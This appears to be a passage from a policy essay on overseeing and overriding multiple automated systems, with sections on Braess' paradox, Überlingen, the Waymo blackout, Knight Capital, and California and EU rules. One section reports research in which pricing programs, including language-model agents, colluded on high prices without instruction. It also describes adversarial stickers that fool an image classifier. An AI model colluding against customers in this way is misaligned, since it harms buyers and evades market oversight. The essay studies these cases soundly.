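| Vehicles that know of the link | Their trip (minutes) | Other vehicles' trip | Average |
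|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Average travel time is lowest when 500 vehicles are informed about the link, but the saving is only 19 seconds. Once more than 1,000 are informed, traffic as a whole is slower than if none were. The informed vehicles still benefit until there are 2,500 of them, so a navigation company has good reason to keep telling its customers about the link long after this has begun to slow everyone else down.

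Acemoglu and colleagues prove which road networks are immune to the paradox when all trips have the same start and destination. The network must be a chain of sections, and within each section every route must include at least one road that no other route uses. On any other network, some set of travel times produces the paradox. The example fails this test because the northern route has no road of its own. Vehicles that cross the link southwards also use its narrow road, and any that crossed northwards would use its wide one.

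They expect few real networks to pass. A network that fails the test produces the paradox only with certain travel times, so the paradox need not be common. But better information doesn't seem to eliminate it. In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) simulated individual vehicles and found that the paradox can still occur when drivers have the kind of information that navigation apps provide.

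### Rivals, attackers and bystanders

On the road, everyone loses, but when sellers disclose prices, they can gain while their customers pay more. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing sellers whose pricing programs learned by trial and error. Each program had data on what all the sellers had charged in the previous round, and nobody had instructed it to cooperate. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both prices then climbed gradually back. A program can retaliate this way only if it has data on what its rival charges.

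Economists disagree about how far this applies to real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn the pattern. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found that prices stayed much closer to the competitive level if the programs also learned from the profits they would have made at other prices. But *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models reached high prices quickly.

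Human sellers can use disclosure in the same way. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, and they found little sign that rising demand or a capacity shortage was the cause.

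Attackers also benefit from knowing how a system works. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used their knowledge of an image classifier's internal workings to design stickers that made it mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Other weaknesses take no expertise to exploit, as when a driver cuts in front of a driverless car knowing that it always gives way. But secrecy offers limited protection, because anyone can watch what a machine does. Eisen, for example, worked out both booksellers' pricing rules from the public listings alone.

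Transparency can compromise the privacy of bystanders, who have the least say in the matter. A delivery robot's camera recordings, for example, show who walked past. The draft IEEE standard that Winfield and colleagues describe calls for warnings about such data, but a warning doesn't remove the pedestrian from the recording. Sharing plans between vehicles can also compromise privacy, since a car that broadcasts its whole route reveals where its passenger is going.

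### Limiting who learns what, and when

The usual reply is that the harm comes from disclosing everything to everyone. The IEEE standard, for example, grades a system's transparency separately for each of five audiences. A company or regulator can also limit what recipients may use the information for, when they get it and how long they keep it. These limits work well against some harms but poorly against others.

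They partly solve the operator's problem, because she can have the plan, the main reason and any specific doubt while the full record goes to engineers. But someone has to choose in advance what she sees and test that choice on people like her, since Tatasciore's participants did no better when they chose for themselves. Showing her less also won't necessarily stop her from agreeing with the system out of habit. The measures that helped in the apartment experiments were having people make their own estimate first and giving them a note about unusual cases. Both changed how people used the information without withholding any of it.

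On the roads, limiting the audience could work in theory, with a planner telling exactly 500 vehicles about the link. But the other 3,500 drivers would each lose two and a half minutes so that those 500 could save 20 minutes, and any navigation company left out could find the link on a map. Limiting the purpose would be more practical. Routing systems could send their plans to a traffic authority, which would use them only to decide when to close the link. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that traffic engineers already restrict drivers' choices in this way, for example with signals that control entry to freeways. This only works if the authority has power over the road as well as the data.

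Collusion is the clearest case for choosing carefully who sees disclosed information. Companies can disclose their pricing rules to a regulator alone, but posted prices are harder to restrict, because customers need them and a rival's program can read any page that a customer can. Where sales are private, delaying publication should help. If the Danish authority had published its figures a year late, or only as averages, a concrete maker could have offered a discount without its competitors noticing straight away.

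When attackers are the concern, giving more people access to a system's details brings more scrutiny but also a greater risk of leaks. A safety certifier can examine source code that the public never sees, but then fewer people look for faults, and the certifier's copy could be stolen. Delaying disclosure is easier to justify here, because the maker can repair a weakness before describing it publicly. That assumes the maker will do the repair, and a firm that can postpone disclosure until it fixes the fault has less reason to hurry.

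For bystanders, limits on how long recordings are kept and what they are used for are probably enough most of the time. A robot could overwrite its camera record after a day unless there had been a collision, and only an investigator would have the right to open the recordings it kept. These limits can fail when no machine registers an accident. If two firms' robots crowd a pedestrian off the kerb without touching her or each other, neither robot will register a collision, and both recordings will be gone by the time she complains a week later.

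## How can people override several systems at once?

An operator who learns that a machine is about to do harm still needs a way to change what it does. If a delivery robot is about to cross a busy road, its supervisor can override it by stopping it where it stands, vetoing the crossing, redirecting it to a quieter street, or taking over and steering it across herself. To stop it, she needs to know little more than that something is wrong. To redirect it, she has to know where else it could safely go. To take over, she needs a live camera picture, a fast connection and her full attention, so she can drive only one robot at a time.

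How much control a veto gives a person depends on what the system does when she doesn't answer. A robot that treats silence as consent will cross the road while she is busy, whereas one that treats it as refusal will wait on the kerb until she is free.

Overriding a group of machines is harder than overriding one. Two people, or a person and a safety device, may give orders that are each sensible but dangerous in combination. Stopping one machine may leave it in another's path. Machines of the same design on the same streets also tend to run into trouble at the same time, so their requests for help arrive together.

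### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo plane carrying two pilots from Bergamo to Brussels. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people died. The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

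A controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes. Each plane also had a collision-avoidance unit, TCAS, which works independently of ground controllers. The unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and altitude. Every second it recalculates how long the planes have until they are closest to each other. At that height, it warns the pilots of traffic when less than 48 seconds remain, and they should only look out for the other plane. At 35 seconds it tells them to climb or descend. They should begin within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute.

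Two units that detect each other coordinate their advice, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". They choose directions that keep the flight paths from crossing. The Boeing was 25 or 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its crew heard "descend".

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alarm at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe warns of the conflict. Over the next 81 seconds, controllers there try eleven times to phone Zurich and can't get through. |
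| 21:33:49 | The last moment at which an order to descend would have kept the planes the required distance apart. |
| 21:34:42 | Both units warn of traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | As his message ends, the Tupolev's unit advises a climb and the Boeing's a descent. The Tupolev starts down, and the Boeing's pilot begins his descent about two seconds later. |
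| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev. |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's unit advises a faster descent. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio. The controller doesn't hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's unit advises a faster climb. The crew keeps descending. |
| 21:35:32 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that the unit's instruction was to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. A few seconds later the controller repeated his order, which seemed to settle the matter. BFU assumes that the crew would have followed the unit's instruction if the controller hadn't spoken first.

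The controller could not see the advice that his order contradicted, because no automatic link sent it to the ground. He depended on the pilots to report it by radio. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the advice came, because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, and the controller's messages to the Tupolev were occupying the frequency. The Boeing's crew reported the advice only 13 seconds before the collision. By then the controller had turned to another desk to handle a third plane, whose call drowned out part of the message. He also could not tell from his radar in time that the Boeing was descending. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing only 100 feet lower than before, which was within the normal tolerance, and the next update came eight seconds before the collision.

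Either the controller's order or the TCAS advice would have been enough without the other. According to BFU, the controller's order would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a review by the US aviation regulator, concludes that the planes would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. TCAS can reverse its advice when a crew goes the wrong way, but at that time it could do so only if, among other conditions, the altitude gap in the new direction had already passed 100 feet. Because both planes were descending at close to the same height, the gap never got that large.

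### Who outranks whom

The rules in force that night did not make clear whether the Tupolev's crew should follow the controller or TCAS. The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the world's aviation rules, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". ICAO's warning never to manoeuvre against TCAS advice appeared in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. The manufacturer's pilots' guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow TCAS advice even when it conflicted with a controller's clearance. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, yet prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS advice. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews from the FAA's guidance, which BFU found unambiguous in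 telling pilots to follow TCAS.

Aviation authorities had already had a warning in January 2001, when a controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS unit advised a climb, but the crew followed the controller. Another jet was descending towards the same airspace on the advice of its own unit. The 747's pilots avoided a collision with an abrupt dive that seriously injured nine people. Japan's investigators urged ICAO to stress that crews must always comply with TCAS, but their recommendations came out a few weeks after the crash at Überlingen.

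In October 2002, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS advice even if a controller contradicted it, unless following it would be too dangerous. ICAO adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, which took effect that November. A new version of TCAS in 2008 could also reverse its advice in more situations, including some in which one plane follows another downwards.

The controller's order was a human override, and it helped to cause the crash. Controllers can still be right to intervene, because the same order a minute earlier would have kept the planes far enough apart that neither unit would have issued an advisory. Controllers can plan minutes ahead for every plane in their airspace. In the last 35 seconds the units have the advantage, because they exchange data directly and coordinate opposite directions, while a controller must speak to one crew at a time over a shared radio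 channel. The revised procedures therefore move authority from the controller to the unit at a definite moment.

If a TCAS unit gives bad advice, perhaps because of a faulty altitude reading, a crew trained to obey it will follow that advice. BFU responds that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS. That is convincing for two planes closing at over 700 knots in the dark, but it would be less convincing for two delivery robots at walking pace, because a person would have time to look.

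### More questions than answers in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a fleet of driverless taxis. Remote staff fell behind with hundreds of cars, as one controller in Zurich had with three planes. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that these workers advise the car and don't drive it. In effect they can veto a car's move, even by not replying, because the car waits for their answer.

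This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which was revising its rules for driverless taxis. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

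Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of those stops the car eventually drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the slow replies. But the total also counts a forty-minute stop the same as a two-minute one, and Waymo gave no durations when the commission asked for them.

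Several experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Waymo later explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

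### How a backlog grows

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. The signals fail, and the cars start sending 80. After *t* minutes, the number of cars waiting is

(80 − 40) × *t* = 40*t*.

At 40 answers a minute, a car that joins the queue *t* minutes after it starts waits another *t* minutes. After ten minutes, 400 cars are standing still, and the next to join will wait ten minutes for a reply that used to take seconds.

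This can't continue indefinitely, because a car that is waiting doesn't reach another dark signal. Suppose that the fleet has 800 cars and that each asks once for every ten minutes it spends moving, which gives 80 requests a minute when all of them are moving. If *W* cars are waiting, the rest send (800 − *W*)/10 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when that equals 40:

(800 − *W*)/10 = 40, so *W* = 400.

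Half the fleet is then stopped at any moment, for ten minutes at a time, even though every car works as designed and the staff answer at full speed throughout.

Waits are longer on real streets, where stopped cars can block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. Answering a car stuck behind another achieves nothing until the one in front moves. In the invented example, suppose that a quarter of all answers go to cars that can't move and have to ask again. The staff then release only 30 cars a minute, the queue settles at 500, and the average stop lasts nearly 17 minutes.

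The obvious remedy is to answer the car at the front of each jam first. Smith argues that this may be difficult for a company whose system treats each car as independent, because a single car's request doesn't show how many others are behind it. He has seen such queues managed poorly elsewhere in the industry and suspected the same here. Poor management can make delays grow well beyond what a shortage of staff would explain.

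Doubling the staff in the example would also let them keep pace, by raising their capacity to 80 answers a minute. Halving the number of requests would do the same, and is closer to what Waymo did. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there enough context to cross dark signals with fewer of the checks it introduced out of caution when its fleet was small. One decision about a district can therefore replace hundreds about single intersections, but a wrong one would affect every car in the district at once, rather than one car at one intersection. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden surges in requests so that it can respond sooner.

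### Clearing the streets

Waymo overrode its whole fleet when it suspended the service. It told its cars to pull over and park, because stopping them where they were would have left more of them in the road. It then brought them back to its depots in waves.

The city had no comparable control. When Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles, he phoned the company's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road. Axios quotes him as saying that Waymo complied, but that the city needed a direct line of communication during such events. Waymo had a hotline for police and fire crews, but the surge of requests that delayed answers to the cars also delayed answers on the hotline, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA's) account of a later hearing.

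Emergency crews could also take over a car on the spot, and Waymo knows of two cases in which they moved one by hand. It is less clear how much the stalled cars obstructed them. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that a company representative told the state commission the cars had obstructed crews in a "small number of instances". *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a supervisor at the city hearing in March showed video of what he described as fire trucks and buses stuck behind "helpless Waymos". City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars.

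### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A Waymo car stops and requests guidance when it is uncertain how to proceed. The trading system of Knight Capital, a US brokerage, did neither when it malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. Knight had failed to install new code on one of its servers, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the SEC's later order against the firm. City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that the system sent about four million unintended orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

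Knight Capital's trading error lasted 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, nearly bankrupting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The system sent an average of nearly 1,500 unintended orders a second, and the eventual loss averaged over $10 million a minute. No person could have vetoed individual orders or redirected the system at that speed, so the only useful override was to stop it from sending orders.

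Knight had a chance to intervene before it lost anything. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that named the router (the software that sends out orders) and identified an error. Advisor.ca reports that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, orders kept going out while technicians looked for the fault. Knight had a tool that monitored its financial risk, but as Quimbee describes it, the tool was not connected to the part of the system that sent orders, so orders would continue even if the firm exceeded its own limits on capital at risk. The SEC (2013) charged Knight with breaking a rule that requires safeguards on firms' access to markets. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about as much as it had lost, on average, in a little over a minute of the trading.

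In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale reads the case as a sign that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Such a control can work without identifying the cause, for example by detecting that 212 customer orders have produced thousands of trades.

If Knight's unintended orders went out at a steady rate, a stop after five minutes would have prevented eight-ninths of them. The firm, which ended up with several billion dollars' worth of shares it didn't want, would still have held whatever it had bought by then, and customers with genuine orders would have had to wait. But when losses rise as fast as Knight's did, it makes sense to stop first and look for the cause afterwards.

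### What an override needs

Everyone involved needs to know whose order counts for each machine at a given moment. This can require barring some people from giving instructions. The Karlsruhe controllers who saw the two planes converging were not allowed to instruct them without first coordinating with Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the BFU thought this would have confused everyone and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

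It also has to be clear when a machine can refuse a human command. Smith raises the possibility that remote staff in San Francisco did send advice and the cars rejected it as unacceptable. Waymo's account doesn't support this, but designers still have to decide whether a car can refuse remote commands. A car that accepts every command will carry out mistaken ones, but if it can refuse, remote staff may be unable to move it.

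The person giving the order also needs to know the current state of every system it affects, including any order that another system has just given. After Überlingen, BFU recommended that TCAS units transmit their advice to controllers automatically. It also asked for displays that show when a safety alarm is out of service. Maintenance had disabled the Zurich controller's visual conflict alarm that night, and he didn't realise it. With the alarm on, he would have had about two and a half minutes' warning.

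An override must reach every affected system, but the fault that causes the emergency may also cut the connection. Maintenance had shut down Zurich's main phone line, and the backup was faulty. Waymo's remote staff could still reach its cars during the December blackout, but Smith notes that a wider loss of wireless service would have left the cars without help. Koopman called the blackout a preview of what an earthquake would bring. Reaching every system is harder when the machines belong to different companies, because one firm's stop command usually does not work on another firm's robots.

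There must also be enough capacity for the worst hour, when every machine requests help at once. BFU recommended that Zurich have at least two controllers on active duty at all times, because one had been working alone while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. For robotaxis, Koopman suggested disaster drills with city officials. Drills could show how many requests a company's staff can handle, and whether a fire crew's call gets through when hundreds of cars are also waiting. A separate line for emergency services would be a sensible precaution even if the drills went well.

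Finally, the group needs a safe state, which may differ from the safe state of each member. Stopping at a traffic light that has lost power can be cautious for one car, but if a hundred cars do it, they can block ambulances from a district. For four years, Smith has pressed for SAE to set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. Under SAE's scale of driving automation, a level 4 vehicle has to reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person. He says a car that pauses in a lane open to traffic, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3.

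Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, can't stop when something goes wrong. They have to stay far enough apart, which each can do only if the others cooperate. Even when machines can stop, someone has to decide in advance where each one goes and in what order. If two delivery firms both program their robots to pull in at the nearest clear doorway when something goes wrong, both fleets may block the same fire exit.

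## What does the law require while the systems are running?

In 2024 California's legislature passed a law requiring driverless-car companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, but the requirement did not take effect until 1 July 2026. It therefore did not apply to the crews who waited on Waymo's hotline on the night of San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

Four bodies of law apply directly to machines while they operate: California's driverless-vehicle rules, the EU's AI Act, the EU's Machinery Regulation, and EU and US rules on automated trading. They differ in what a company must disclose, to whom, and who can stop the machine. Only the trading rules deal at any length with how machines from different firms affect one another.

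### California's thirty seconds and two minutes

The 2024 law, AB 1777, left much of the detail to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to driverless-car companies. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the finished rules on 28 April. The legal text for commercial services is in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*.

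Under these rules, a company must keep a phone line open for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads, and each car must have a two-way voice link to remote staff. Someone who knows the car's situation must answer either within 30 seconds. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. A firefighter who has never dealt with the company can therefore have its car stopped or moved.

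The rules require companies to answer within 30 seconds but set no deadline for moving the car out of the way. The 30-second deadline applies to calls from officials, not to the cars' own requests for help, which piled up during the blackout. A company could meet it by reserving a few staff for the hotline while hundreds of its cars waited at dark intersections, though even that would be an improvement for the fire crew.

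The legal text requires access to a manual override system only if a car has one. In that case, police and firefighters must be able to use it, and the company must train them. The DMV's announcement lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the requirements, but a manufacturer that leaves the system out has no such duty. Its car then depends on remote staff, who can't help if the connection fails.

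Officials can also send a driverless-car company an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies an area and how long to avoid it. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The rules require only that the company give this direction, although the announcement describes a ban under which any car already inside must exit and no other may enter. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that a draft went further than the 2024 law, so the DMV changed the wording to match the law and say that a manufacturer "must issue direction to its fleet". A company that sends the instruction after 90 seconds has met the deadline even if its cars are stuck behind one another and can't move. The DMV can still restrict the company's permit if cars stay in the zone, but it doesn't have to.

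Each message goes to one manufacturer, so an official who wants three companies' cars out of a street has to contact all three. The law lets her identify the place by address, intersection or coordinates and send the message by any commonly available method. This is convenient for a fire captain with a phone, but it means the law does not require every fleet to support a common signal. A company has 30 business days to set up a new official to send these messages, so she has to plan ahead.

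The same rules opened California's roads to driverless freight vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, but the law exempts these trucks from the voice link and from giving crews access to an override. The DMV may write separate requirements for them. Until it does, the law guarantees crews who might need to move these trucks less help than it does with lighter driverless vehicles, even though the trucks are harder to push out of the way.

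### What California companies have to disclose

Before a company launches a service in California, it has to tell local authorities which roads its cars will use, at what times and in what conditions. The state's DMV receives a description of the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The law firm Covington contrasts this with the federal system, in which safety self-assessments are voluntary and companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions. The DMV dropped the idea of collecting all the supporting evidence, which it thought could be highly technical and voluminous, and instead asks companies to explain how the evidence supports their case. It may bring in outside experts to review the explanation.

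Once the cars are running, companies report collisions, hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles. The DMV has stopped collecting "disengagement" reports, which listed every time a test driver switched the automation off. It concluded that they gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary interventions. Companies now report a test driver's takeover only if it follows a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the automation from driving reliably.

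That is a sensible way to reduce noise in the data, but it may miss some problems between systems. Suppose two companies' cars each wait for the other at a narrow bridge until a test driver takes over. Neither car has malfunctioned, so neither company has to report a system failure. The report on hard braking wouldn't cover it either, because both cars are standing still.

A light inside the cabin must show passengers when the automation is engaged, but it is of little use to pedestrians. The company must either tell passengers what personal data the car collects beyond what it needs to drive safely or anonymise that data. The car must also send its location and status over a communication link to the company's own remote staff. None of these duties gives another company's car any information.

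### How the DMV stopped a fleet

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car commits a traffic violation. According to Covington, the company has 72 hours to respond. The DMV then investigates and, as The Washington Times (2026) reports, may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company can't fix the problem.

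The DMV can make a restriction fairly precise by limiting the number of cars, the area, the hours or the types of road, or by requiring a person in each car. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but the restriction can begin at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company may request a hearing within five days and must get one within 21 days of asking. The restriction stays in place in the meantime. To have the restriction lifted, the company must give the DMV data on how it has dealt with the problem.

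On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all the traffic behind them. A traffic break is a human override of several vehicles at once, and it works only if every vehicle recognises it.

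The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. The ban became public on 17 November. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Its driverless cars could still use ordinary streets. Waymo also planned to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

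The order came six days after the first of the November incidents, faster than a legislature could have acted. But the DMV said that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and that the hazard had recurred despite corrective actions and restrictions. Counted from May, the response took nearly six months. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state.

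Waymo also suspended freeway service in its markets outside California, where the DMV has no authority. The company called this a precaution while it evaluated its performance. All its cars presumably had the same weakness, so a regulator that stops one part of a fleet can prompt the company to stop the rest.

The case is good evidence that the DMV will use its power over permits. It doesn't show how well the 30-second and two-minute rules work, because the order didn't rest on either.

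### Fines for blocking a fire engine

Under the April rules, a company has to answer an emergency crew but doesn't have to send anyone to help. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, argues for changing this on behalf of California's cities, whose emergency staff could have to deal with a stalled car themselves. The governor signed the bill, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028, more than two and a half years after the blackout.

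*SB 1246* (2026), the enacted text reproduced by GovBuddy, will require the company to dispatch a technician immediately when a car is blocking traffic or an emergency crew asks for help. A city or county can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure. It can also seek up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that interferes with an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician.

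These sums are modest for a large company. People had to retrieve at most 63 cars during the San Francisco blackout. Even if every one of those cars had held up an emergency operation for over half an hour after a request, the second penalty would have been at most $630,000. The court may also reduce that penalty for circumstances beyond the company's control. The money goes to the city or county, so a patient whose ambulance arrived late would have to seek compensation another way.

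The law's other provisions may matter more. Companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they expect, and enough staff to respond immediately when a car or an official asks for support. The staffing duty therefore covers the cars' own requests, which the 30-second rule leaves out. An earlier version, which GovBuddy's summary still describes, would have required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, or 267 people for a fleet of 800. The final law leaves the number to the company's own analysis. That avoids tying the staffing level to today's technology, but a company that underestimates its peak demand will hire too few people. The law also excuses companies from the staffing duty when a broader telecommunications failure, which a major earthquake could cause, cuts off their cars.

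If a shared fault immobilises a large part of a fleet, the company will have to tell local authorities, without being asked, where the affected cars are and what state they are in. But this duty applies only when the fault affects "a substantial number" of one manufacturer's cars. If ten cars from each of four companies block a street because their driving rules conflict, perhaps none of the companies will have a fleetwide failure to report.

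The DMV will publish quarterly summary statistics for each manufacturer, drawn from records of crashes, obstructions and technicians' response times. Cities can then compare companies, and a company that responds slowly will find it harder to describe each incident as exceptional.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, written while the bill and the DMV's rules were both pending, objected that the bill would impose rigid mandates and contradict rules that had already had three rounds of public comment. The final law keeps the 30-second and two-minute duties and adds to them, so there is little contradiction on those points. The complaint about rigidity is somewhat persuasive where the law fixes a number, such as the 30-minute threshold, but less so where it tells the DMV to set guidelines for technicians' arrival times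 that take account of location, traffic and the type of incident.

### The EU's AI Act

California regulates driverless cars in detail. The EU's AI Act covers nearly every kind of AI system, but most of its requirements apply only to those it classes as high-risk, such as programs used to decide who gets a loan or a job interview. Most of these requirements don't apply to driverless cars, because the EU regulates their safety through vehicle law.

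A high-risk system must keep logs automatically (Article 12) and come with enough information for the organisation using it to interpret its output (Article 13). Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. Article 15 requires the system to be accurate, robust and secure.

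Article 14 also requires the system's design to help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiments with unmanned vehicles suggest this will be difficult, because fuller displays didn't reliably help people reject wrong advice. A company could give overseers everything Article 13 requires, and they could still approve nearly every recommendation.

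Two of these provisions mention other systems. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people "or other systems". Annex IV, which lists the technical documents a provider must prepare, requires a description of how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. If the booksellers' pricing programs had been high-risk, which they almost certainly weren't, each maker would have had to describe how its program responded to outside data such as a rival's price, and doing so might have revealed the missing price ceiling.

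But the documents go to regulators, not to the maker of the other system. Each provider can describe the systems it expects its own to interact with, but nobody has to compare the two descriptions. Article 14 provides the stop button for whoever oversees that one system. If a high-risk system harms outsiders through its effect on someone else's system, the article gives those outsiders no way to stop either system.

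Article 50(1) requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty applies well beyond high-risk systems, but it protects only natural persons, so two software agents can negotiate without identifying themselves. If a person takes over for the seller halfway through, however, the buyer's agent is dealing with a human and the duty applies. The agent's designer therefore has to build in the disclosure even if the agent will nearly always deal with software.

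Article 50(1) of the Act, which requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems, including a stop button, were due to start the same day, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The Machinery Regulation

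The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, is the more specific EU law for robots in factories, warehouses and fields. As passed in 2024, the AI Act would also have applied its high-risk requirements directly to AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The 2026 amendments largely left such machines to machinery law and allowed the European Commission to add requirements about AI under that law.

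Under the design requirements in Annex III of the regulation, a machine that can change its own behaviour and works with some autonomy must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. The text gives the example of "what it is going to do and why". Few other laws require a machine to communicate both its plan and its reasons while it is operating. The requirement covers only communication to operators, so a visitor crossing the warehouse floor has no equivalent right to an explanation.

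Where relevant, a mobile machine that works autonomously must also have a supervisory function, which lets a person receive information from the machine remotely, and stop it, restart it or send it to a safe position. The information must give that person a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving, and alert them to present or imminent danger. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

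This last rule means that the machine can't run without supervision, whereas many systems carry on by default until someone intervenes. But the regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise. A supervisor responsible for forty robots may technically have a complete view of each and still be unable to follow them all when several raise an alarm at once.

When machines work together, the regulation also says that a machine's stop controls must halt related equipment if it would be dangerous for that equipment to continue. In a bottling plant, for instance, the stop control on the filling machine may also need to halt the conveyor that feeds bottles to it, or the bottles will pile up and break.

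The rule applies only to machinery designed to work together. The two delivery firms whose robots retreat to the same doorway didn't design their fleets as one installation, so a stop button on one firm's robot needn't affect the other's. But whoever combines robots from several suppliers into a single warehouse installation may well have to provide a common stop.

### Trading rules

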